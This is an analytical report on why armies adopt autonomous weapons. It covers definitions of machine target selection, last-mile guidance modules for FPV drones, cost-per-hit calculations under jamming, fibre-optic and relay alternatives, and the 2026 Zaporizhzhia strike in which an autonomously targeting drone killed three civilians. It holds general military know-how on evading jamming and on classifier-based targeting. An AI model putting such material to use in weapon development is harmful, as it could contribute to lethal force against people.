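# Economic Drivers of Machine Lethal Decision-Making in Autonomous Weapons

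## What does it mean for a machine to make a lethal choice?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some definitions include older weapons such as landmines and the radar-directed guns that warships use to shoot down missiles. States have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict autonomous weapons, mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Meanwhile, the parts have become cheap, and armies and companies have found reasons to buy and sell the weapons. Economic pressure can move the choice of a target from a person to a machine, but recognising when this has happened requires a fairly exact idea of what that choice is.

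### Definitions and target profiles

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets without human intervention. Many states share this definition. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares the reading with a stored description, called the target profile, and strikes if they match. A mine's target profile may be no more than a certain weight on a plate, while a drone's might be the outline and heat signature of a type of armoured vehicle.

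A profile describes a kind of thing, not an individual. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where and when, as Davison explains for the ICRC in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, but AI matters because it lets designers build profiles for messier objects. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) points out that AI may also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

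The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a revision of an earlier directive, defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its more useful definition is of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track and rank those targets, time its own shot and home in. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, regards this as the most significant clarification in the revised text.

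The two definitions differ in places. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Directive does not apply to them. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons also depends on intention and procedure. A missile that finds its target only after launch still qualifies, provided that its crew follow tactics that make the chosen target likely to be the only thing in view when the seeker activates. If the crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, it would in effect be selecting its own target.

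Parties to the CCW agreed on a shared characterisation of autonomous weapons only in September 2026. As InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported it, the wording covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Even the verbs were disputed, and the chair of the talks had put "identify" back into an earlier draft, as Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, noted. Adding a verb can narrow the category, because a weapon must then perform every listed task to qualify. In that draft, from December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS (2025), the convention's group of governmental experts, also specified that a system is not excluded because a person set the parameters of its targets. The chair made the same point more sharply at the September session, according to the United Nations transcript, saying that a system is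 still autonomous if a person names a class of targets and the system works out which objects within it to hit. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had diluted the text in the last hours. The text is not binding, but it matches the positions of the ICRC and the Pentagon on the point that matters most here, which is that naming a class of things to destroy is not the same as selecting a target.

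### One attack, step by step

An attack has six steps: finding an object, identifying it, choosing it over other objects, approving the use of force against it, carrying out the strike, and keeping (or losing) the ability to abort. The table shows who or what normally performs each step in four systems. A person steers a piloted drone throughout. A drone with last-mile autonomy completes an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, usually after the radio link is lost. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve.

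| Step | Piloted drone | Drone with last-mile autonomy | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, through the camera | Pilot, through the camera | Software, from collected data | Software, inside an area a person has set |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software prompts | Software proposes, analyst checks | Software, by matching a target profile |
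| Choose | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Software ranks, person picks | Software |
| Approve | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander, before the software takes over | Commander | Nobody for the particular target; a person approved the activation |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | People, with whatever weapon they assign | Software |
| Abort | Pilot, while the link holds | Pilot, until the link fails | Commander, until the weapon is beyond recall | A supervisor, if there is one and time allows |

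The Bumblebee, a drone that companies led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine, has last-mile autonomy. Once a person has selected the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes its newer interceptor drones similarly, with the operator selecting the incoming aircraft and giving the command to engage before the system guides itself. Both drones apply force without a person steering them, but neither is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition when used this way, because locking on to a target that a person picked does not count as selecting one.

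The drones in the two columns nevertheless differ little. Software that can track a tank a pilot has marked must already be able to tell that tank from its background, and much of the same ability would help it find tanks nobody has marked. According to Transformer, people often remain involved in today's weapons because of hardware limits, but sometimes only because of a software choice. It can also be unclear where a person's choice ends. In July 2026, people directed a Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators believe software then picked the object to hit.

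The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support software because a person approves every strike, but the software selects which people or buildings that person considers. Israel's army says that its analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The dispute over Lavender, a targeting tool the army reportedly used in Gaza, is about how much human judgment that approval involved.

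The ICRC takes something like the view that no machine makes a choice in any of these columns. It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, whatever proponents of the technology may call the machine's part. This seems right for legal purposes, and it means that a person who decides at the moment of activation must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. There is still a practical difference, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon accepts whatever matches the target profile, and which vehicle is hit depends on what drives past. "Lethal choice" here refers to that last step, target selection, and does not imply that the software understands or intends anything.

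### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and policy writers often describe human control over a weapon by the person's place in a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves the particular target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation, or nobody can intervene in time.

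Outlook India cautions that human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are not universally agreed legal classes. They would make poor ones, because they do not match the definitions and a weapon can move between them. The Directive counts an "operator-supervised" weapon as autonomous even though it has a human on the loop. A drone with last-mile autonomy has a human in the loop when the pilot chooses the target, but perhaps not ten seconds later. Scharre notes that the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system both have modes with different levels of autonomy, so their category depends on a setting. Jamming can also take the human out of a supervised drone's loop without anyone deciding to do so.

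The labels also don't indicate the quality of human control. An officer is in the loop whether they approve a hundred proposals in an hour or spend a day on one. A more useful measure is how much control a person has, meaning their practical ability to understand, decide on and stop a use of force. States disagree about how much to require. The American formula is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the level open, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls for "meaningful human control".

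### Close-in guns and the widening of use

Machines have been engaging targets at sea for decades. A close-in weapon system, which joins a radar to a rapid-firing gun, is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. The US Navy has had one, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is an autonomous weapon by the definitions above. In its automatic mode, it detects a fast object, checks its speed and course against a profile, and fires if they match. A sailor can switch the mode on and break off the engagement, but has no time to consider each missile.

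Few people object to the Phalanx gun. Almost everything that flies at a warship at such high speed is a missile. The gun stays with the ship, usually with no civilians nearby, and fires for seconds at a time under the supervision of a trained crew. The ICRC finds that most current autonomous weapons operate under roughly similar conditions, against missiles, radars and warships, and almost all with real-time supervision. Mines are the major exception. Armies scattered them widely and left them active for years with no way to call them off, and the results were so bad that many states banned anti-personnel mines. Mines use far simpler technology than the Phalanx, but the conditions of their use made them worse.

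Machines already engage targets, so the change to watch is the growing range of contexts in which people use them to do so. The ICRC reports that both the targets and the situations are broadening, and it proposes limits on target type, duration, area, situation and supervision. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute likewise began with controls on a weapon's parameters of use, including the type of target, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. Counting the user as well, use is widening in five ways.

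How wide a choice the machine makes depends partly on the kind of target. The choice is narrowest for objects that are military by their nature, such as a missile. It is wider for objects that are military only because of how someone is using them, such as a lorry or a house, and a sensor can rarely detect use. People are the hardest targets to judge. A soldier who is surrendering or wounded is no longer a lawful target, and that change may take a second and leave the soldier's heat signature the same.

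*Place.* Open sea and a sealed-off stretch of front contain few bystanders. A town contains little else.

*Duration.* A gun that fires during an incoming attack relies on facts that are seconds old, whereas a weapon that loiters for hours relies on its commander's earlier judgement, which may no longer hold if, for example, a school bus has since entered the area. The Directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, which Scharre reads as ruling out weapons without bounds on either.

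*Ability to intervene.* This runs from a crew with a working switch to a drone that nobody can reach.

Navies were the first users of autonomous weapons. Armies, police forces and private security firms differ from navies in their training, the law that governs their use of force and who can hold them accountable. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could also become more accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations.

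A weapon can be narrow on one line and wide on another. An armed robot fixed to a warehouse gate would be narrow on movement but wide on both target and user. Widening on several lines at once also compounds the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a profile wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in ten thousand. If a weapon monitors a nearly empty sector for ten minutes and five civilian vehicles pass, it will make a wrong match about once in two thousand uses. If the same weapon, running the same software, monitors a city road for a week and fifty thousand civilian vehicles pass, it will make about five wrong matches in a single use.

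### Some economic terms

Whether buyers push in this direction depends partly on money. A *dual-use component* is a civilian product that also works in a weapon. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine whose image recognition runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, credited "cheap compute" and "advanced commercial manufacturing" with the spread of low-cost precise strikes. Civilian customers have already paid for much of the development of such parts, and weapon makers also benefit from the volume those customers buy.

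*Cost per hit* is total spending on attacks divided by the number that strike their target. If each attempt costs the same, this is the price of an attempt divided by the hit rate. In an invented example, a $500 drone that hits one time in five costs $2,500 per hit. If $300 of computer and software raises the hit rate to one in two, the drone costs $800, but each hit costs only $1,600. A buyer who judges by cost per hit will pay for autonomy whenever it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than the price.

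If a drone destroys the wrong car, the measure includes only a miss and the price of one drone. It omits what the people in the car have lost. Their loss is an *external cost*, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller and so is not included in the price. Courts, compensation or political embarrassment may make the buyer bear some of it. Otherwise, a weapon can be cheap for the army that buys it even when it causes heavy losses for the people who live where it flies.

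Finally, *demand from buyers* differs from *promotion by sellers*. An army that loses drones to jamming and asks for ones that can finish an attack on their own is expressing demand. Schmidt leads companies that sell drones, so he was promoting when he said that two layers of drones, one to watch and one to bomb, would make it "essentially impossible to invade a country by land". The difference matters because restraint among sellers could slow the shift if promotion drives it, but if demand drives it, a company that refuses to sell may only hand the order to a competitor. In practice the two are hard to separate. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon's Project Agincourt connects robotics companies directly with military units and ties later investment to performance in exercises and combat, so the people who state the need will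 work alongside those who profit from meeting it.

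## Why do armies pay for drones that can finish an attack without a pilot?

Ukraine's most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. A pilot steers it into the target while watching video from its camera. Both the video and the steering commands travel by radio, so the attack usually fails if the link breaks in the last few seconds. Last-mile autonomy, which lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot, is mainly a way to prevent those failures.

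### How jamming makes pilots miss

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 to 300 metres, while larger, generator-powered equipment disrupts much wider areas. The portable jammers cut the link during the drone's final approach, when the pilot most needs it. A drone flying at 80 km/h takes more than 13 seconds to cross 300 metres, long enough for a lorry to turn off the road.

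Pilots also miss because Ukraine's jammers interfere with its own drones, hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. Operators told Bondar that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50%.

It is hard to say how many of these failures jamming causes. The drone news site DroneXL (2026), citing a Times report, says that roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash because of Russian jamming. In *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that jamming had cut hit rates to between 30 and 50%, and to 10% for new pilots. The 90% figure probably describes badly jammed sectors or less skilled crews, because no group of pilots could hit 30%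 of the time if jamming brought down nine drones in ten everywhere. Ukrainian officers say their own Lima jamming system stops 70 to 95% of radio-controlled drones in its area, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* cautions that nobody has independently verified this.

### Handing over the last few hundred metres

With last-mile autonomy, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video feed. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot found a moving lorry on the screen and flipped a switch to select it. One algorithm then followed the lorry from frame to frame while another flew the drone. If the pilot does this 500 metres out and a portable jammer at the target reaches only 300 metres, the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal by the time it comes within the jammer's range.

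The technique works in combat, at least sometimes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russia, in which a Ukrainian drone continues its attack after losing its signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said his unit could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. Neither account gives a success rate for such attacks.

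Last-mile autonomy helps only if the pilot can get close enough to see the target. Some systems therefore have a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area in the hope of regaining the link on the other side. Even then, the attack can fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw". He said crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target, the cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and the software had trouble following moving ones. Russia had similar problems. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

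The technology seems to have improved since the manufacturer spoke in May 2025. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) described a Fourth Law system that lets an operator mark a target, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, from up to 1,000 metres away. These figures are specifications, not test results, but the Ukrainian government's recent trials, discussed below, suggest that locking on at 500 metres is no longer unusual.

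### What the module costs

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module is a camera and small computer that fit onto other companies' drones. The company says the module costs from $150, adds 10 to 20% to the price of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The company was already publicizing the claims about hit rates and added cost in July 2025, when it raised money from investors, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025).

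Other reports give lower prices. CSIS reports $50 to $100, DroneXL reports about $70, and UAS Vision reports $100 in *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. The figures may differ partly because some are the cost of parts and others are bulk or retail prices.

The $150 price and the 10 to 20% increase are consistent only if the drone costs between $750 and $1,500 without the module. The company's daytime drone costs about $480 with the module included, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A $150 module would therefore add 45% to the price of a $330 drone. The company's percentage makes more sense if the module costs $50 to $70, or if the drone is a more expensive one such as the company's night version, which RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists at 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,100). Either way, the module is cheap. The drone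 maker Vyriy sells a model with a TFL-1 for 18,500 hryvnias (less than $500). In Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025), its representative called this price highly competitive even against an ordinary FPV drone.

### Who measured the hit rates?

The evidence on hit rates is much weaker than the evidence on price. The Fourth Law has claimed both a two- to fivefold and a two- to fourfold improvement in hit rates. Defence Matters observed that nobody had published independent test data. DroneXL mentions a rise from 20% to 80% in "preliminary brigade-level data", but doesn't give the number of flights or the conditions. The Fourth Law also declines to say exactly how many modules it has delivered, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted on the link blog skybrian. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the company's successes with its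 total sales.

In a small trial by one frontline unit, the first ten launches all hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relayed a report in Le Monde. If the true hit rate were 50%, ten hits in a row would happen about once in a thousand such trials, so the module clearly worked well under those conditions. But ten hits in a row would happen about once in nine trials even if the true rate were 80%, and ten launches by one unit can't show how the module performs in bad weather, under heavy jamming or with tired crews.

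The other widely quoted figure is a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%. It comes from Bondar's CSIS report, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated it on the day of publication, so the two are not separate evidence. Bondar writes that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but she did not measure the rates. Some of the interviewees therefore worked in the industry that sells the technology. The official in the 2024 Reuters article had also predicted a rate of about 80% for drones with AI before her report came out. Her interviewees may have seen that prediction come true, or they may have been repeating it.

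The size of the improvement depends on who was flying before. Moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second is a fivefold rise, although Bondar summarises it as three- to fourfold. For a skilled pilot who already hits 30 to 50% of the time, reaching 75% would improve the rate only 1.5 to 2.5 times. Her finding that armies can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine is roughly the same claim in different units, not independent support, because a hit rate of 12% implies about eight drones per hit and a rate of 75% implies 1.3.

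The most recent figure comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which stated in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Because this is a count of hits rather than a hit rate, it would rise tenfold if units flew ten times as many of these drones and hit just as often as before. Better record-keeping might also explain some of the rise. Monthly entries in the military's system for logging missions of all kinds grew from about 196,000 to more than 1.8 million over the same nine months, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). The ministry does not explain how it counts AI-guided hits, so the size of this effect is unknown.

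Units also have a reason to report these hits, because Ukrainian soldiers earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment. The Fourth Law said in September 2025 that strikes with a TFL-1 would earn extra points. Each point is worth about 10,000 hryvnias, more than half the price of Vyriy's drone.

The ministry's tests are more informative than its count. The ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, invited seven companies to attempt the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed and, according to the ministry's announcement, were recommended for procurement.

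A system that hits only 20% of the time would pass such a test about one time in ten, so most of the six are very unlikely to be that poor. But a system that hits half the time would pass half the time, so a pass does not establish a hit rate of 80%. The published scenario does not mention jamming, and the ministry reports no results for ordinary pilots on the same course. None of the available figures compares the same drones against the same defences with and without a module, which a careful buyer would want to see.

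### When does the module pay for itself?

A buyer may not need to know precisely how much the module raises the hit rate, because the module is so cheap. Suppose a drone costs *C* and hits with probability *p*, so the cost per hit is *C*/*p*. A module that costs *m* and multiplies the hit rate by *k* changes the cost per hit to (*C* + *m*)/(*kp*), which is lower than *C*/*p* whenever *k* is greater than 1 + *m*/*C*.

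If a $150 module doubles the hit rate of a $1,000 drone that hits 20% of the time, the cost per hit falls from $5,000 to $2,875. The break-even value of *k* is 1.15, so the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate above 23%. For the $330 drone from the earlier calculation, break-even is about 1.45, or a rise from 20% to 29%. Both values are well below the lowest improvement The Fourth Law claims, so the module would still be a good purchase even if the company were exaggerating a great deal. This is probably why the lack of independent tests has not put buyers off.

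But the value of *k* depends on how well the pilot would have done without the module. Transformer reports that autonomous drones are still less accurate than skilled humans. In an invented example, a skilled pilot hits 60% of the time with a good link and never without one, while the module hits 50% of the time either way. Every drone gets close enough for its pilot to mark a target. With the same prices as before, the costs are as follows.

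| Share of attacks in which jamming cuts the link | Pilot's hit rate | Cost per hit with pilot alone | Cost per hit with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | $1,667 | $2,300 |
| 25% | 45% | $2,222 | $2,300 |
| 50% | 30% | $3,333 | $2,300 |
| 75% | 15% | $6,667 | $2,300 |

The module becomes cheaper once jamming cuts the link in just over a quarter of attacks. A pilot can leave the module switched off when the link is good, so it would add less to the cost per hit in the first row, which would be $1,917 rather than $2,300. Jamming thus creates much of the demand for last-mile autonomy, and a defender who spends more on jammers gives the attacker a stronger reason to buy modules.

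The sum leaves out several factors, some of which favour the module. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while an ordinary FPV pilot needs many hours of flying. Crews also need fewer attempts, which gives the enemy less time to find them and shoot back. An army that is short of pilots may care more about these benefits than about the money.

The formula's other omissions make the module look better than it is. A hit may not destroy anything, and current systems can generally reach a tank but not reliably strike its weakest point. The enemy adapts with camouflage and decoys, so developers have to keep retraining the software, and *k* may fall between updates. The formula also leaves out the external cost of a miss that hits someone's house.

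### Cables and relays

The two armies have also found ways to keep the pilot connected despite jamming, though manufacturers sometimes present autonomy as the inevitable answer to it. The simplest is a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so radio jamming has no effect and the pilot can steer, change targets or abort until impact.

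Russia was using fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a cable, in significant numbers from mid-2024. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. In mid-2025, Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production, and a Ukrainian company commander said that his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones. Both armies faced some of the heaviest jamming in the world and chose to expand a simpler technology that kept a person in control, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim that jamming leaves armies no alternative to autonomy.

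Fibre-optic cables also have drawbacks. Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov said that fitting one to Russia's Molniya drone would reduce its range and warhead size, though it could still reach targets up to 20 kilometres away. The Institute for the Study of War reported a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russian units near Kharkiv still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked operators trained to fly fibre-optic ones. Such units would benefit from a module that a soldier can learn to use in a day.

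Another option is a relay drone, which stays high or further back and passes signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. This helps when a hill blocks the direct path. In a mesh network, many drones pass signals to one another, so the link may survive the loss of a single path. Hindustan Times reports that Russia began using mesh networks in 2025 and relied on them more heavily after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. CSIS cautions that relays are not always available or reliable in fast-changing conditions. Relays also still use radio, so they make jamming harder but, unlike a cable, do not make it impossible.

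An army can compare all of these options with the same calculation. A cable or a share in a relay drone has a cost *m* and an improvement *k*, just as a module does, although a fair comparison would also have to count the lost range and smaller warhead. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed for this comparison. The best option probably depends on the mission, with cables doing well at short range against heavy jamming and modules doing well where crews are inexperienced or the terrain would snag a cable.

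The pace of adoption also suggests that autonomy has been a choice. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In September 2025, Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would have guidance like his within six to nine months. A year later, the defence ministry said that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, but that autonomous guidance still needed to be scaled up. Use is growing quickly, though Azhnyuk's prediction was probably too optimistic.

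### Paying for steering

All of this spending goes toward better steering. With the TFL-1, the operator selects the target before the software takes over, and the defence ministry says a human still decides whether to strike. The saving comes from no longer needing a radio link after that decision. It would be just as large if a commander spent ten minutes considering each target, provided the target stayed in view.

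Letting the software also choose the target would therefore add little to this saving, because a pilot who already has a tank on the screen can mark it in a moment at almost no cost. Software target selection becomes more valuable when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target, because last-mile autonomy then has nothing to lock on to. A cable or relay might restore the pilot's view, but a drone that can find its own target does not need it.

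## What pushes armies to let the machine choose the target?

On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had launched the group towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no radio link to the drones after launch. According to a New York Times investigation, which Hindustan Times summarises, the drone's software chose what to hit on the way in, most likely the station's propane tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone missed because it failed to get round a nearby building, and that it exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their injuries.

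Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Earlier claims concern soldiers and other fighters. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a single test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters, ordered to destroy everything they encountered, killed two Russian soldiers. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports that UN experts suggested a Turkish-made drone had hunted fighters in Libya in 2020.

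### What the wreckage shows

The evidence that no person picked the final target comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined wreckage and spoke to the Times. The drones carried cameras but no antennas that could reach an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. That makes it very likely that nobody was steering them at the end. It doesn't prove that the drones chose their own target, because a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without anyone steering it.

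Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin boards in two of the drones. These small computers retail from $249 and are popular with students and robotics developers. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the boards were its product, according to The Insider, so the identification does not depend on Ukrainian testimony. But a drone with this board can still be under human control. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes a downed attack drone in which analysts found both the board and a radio modem, through which Russian operators could fly it from up to 150 kilometres away.

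The best evidence is the unencrypted data on the board, which let specialists read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that set out which kinds of object it would attack. The public has only the officials' description of that code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the reporters photographed boards from two largely intact drones, and that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Even if the officials are right about everything, the claim that the drone was aiming at the propane tanks is an inference from its training and destination, since no operator was watching and it hit something else.

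The accounts also differ on how much the operators decided. The Insider and Meduza report that the operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, while Hindustan Times reports that they sent it to an area without designating a target. In the first account, the software only picked the point to aim at, which is close to what last-mile autonomy already does, while in the second it selected the target itself. In both, nobody could see the apartment building in front of the drone or call off the attack.

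### A change of software

As Hindustan Times points out, a drone with last-mile autonomy already has the airframe, camera and computer it needs to choose a target, so the extra step is mostly software. When a pilot marks a lorry, the tracking software receives a patch of the image to follow. To do without the pilot, developers have the patch supplied by a classifier, a program trained to recognise certain kinds of object.

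A classifier for one kind of object can run on a consumer computer board. The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone, by contrast, looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Most of the cost of such software is in development, so the cost per drone falls as more are built. A hypothetical development cost of $500,000 would add $500 to each of 1,000 drones, or $5 to each of 100,000.

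An army that starts with simple trackers may have to buy better computers to let the machine choose targets, and a Jetson Orin costs more than the reported price of The Fourth Law's last-mile module. A good classifier also needs pictures of its targets from many angles and in many kinds of weather, plus pictures of everything it must not confuse with them. If a developer in a hurry skimps on the second set, the drone will still find propane tanks but may mistake other objects for them.

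Russia and Ukraine are both trying weapons that choose their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence has reported Jetson boards in Russia's V2U drone and S-71M cruise missile and in a Shahed variant, and Ukrainian officials say that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza, which cites the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from the Crimea tests.

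Since the extra step is cheap, an army needs only a modest reason to take it. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, gives several in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that approving every attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. His essay offers little data, but it covers most of the reasons armies give. Two more are the shortage of trained operators and the danger that radio signals pose to the people who send them.

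### Staying off the radio

An enemy can find and attack an operator who transmits. A drone with no control link does not reveal its operator's location, so armies have a reason to cut the link even where jamming is light.

A drone under radio silence can fly to the coordinates of a fixed target, such as a petrol station, without having to choose or recognise it. Recognition helps when the drone arrives slightly off course, and it is essential when the target moves or its location is unknown. When the location is unknown, the commander relies on the classifier to tell a military lorry from a baker's van in an area the commander cannot see.

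A drone guided by fibre-optic cable would also have emitted no radio signal. Meduza identifies the Zaporizhzhia drones as Molniyas, the model that Beskrestnov thought could reach targets 20 kilometres away on a cable, and the petrol station was 14 kilometres from the front. A launch site behind the line would have added to that distance, so it is not certain that a cable would have worked. But Russia may well have been able to keep a pilot watching, and the strike looks more like part of a trial than something Russia had to do.

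A drone with no link also sends back no video, so its unit does not know whether to send another drone. In Ukraine, units earn points for confirmed strikes, and a second drone would have to watch the first to confirm its strike. This gives crews some incentive to keep a link.

### How much time does approval take?

Speed is the reason officials seem most comfortable giving. The British Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes a network that will share targeting data across the armed forces so that they can "act faster than our adversaries". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues more generally that AI processes information faster than any human team can, which shortens the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

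Armies can get most of the benefit of speed with a person still choosing the target, so the need for speed does not by itself justify removing that person. Suppose a strike comes 30 minutes after the first sighting, and the commander's approval takes one of those minutes. Software that handles the data faster might cut the other 29 minutes to five. Removing the commander as well would save only one more minute.

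Human approval takes up a larger share of the delay as the rest of the process gets faster. Once everything else takes ten seconds, a one-minute approval accounts for 86% of the delay, and the commander looks like the bottleneck. Armies that automate the search for targets to save time will thus create a reason to automate the choice later, even if nobody intended it at the start.

How much a minute's delay matters depends on the target. It is critical against an incoming missile, which is why ships have automatic guns. Yet POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example from the defence ministry in which drones approach an island base and human "deciders" at a headquarters still confirm the threat. A minute matters less against a lorry that might turn off the road, and not at all against a petrol station, so speed cannot explain the choice of an autonomous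 drone in Zaporizhzhia.

### One person, many drones

A pilot who steers by video can fly only one drone at a time, and armies want each operator to control more. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones controlled by one soldier. A researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology credited an algorithm that lets the drones plan their own flight paths when jammed. Nobody has independently verified the display. Even if it was genuine, it concerned navigation and did not show who would choose the drones' targets.

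American practice is more modest so far. In October 2026, the US Air Force said that an F-22 pilot had given high-level tactical directions to one uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out. According to Carey, Ukraine says it is moving toward having fewer operators supervise more aircraft, with fully autonomous engagements to follow.

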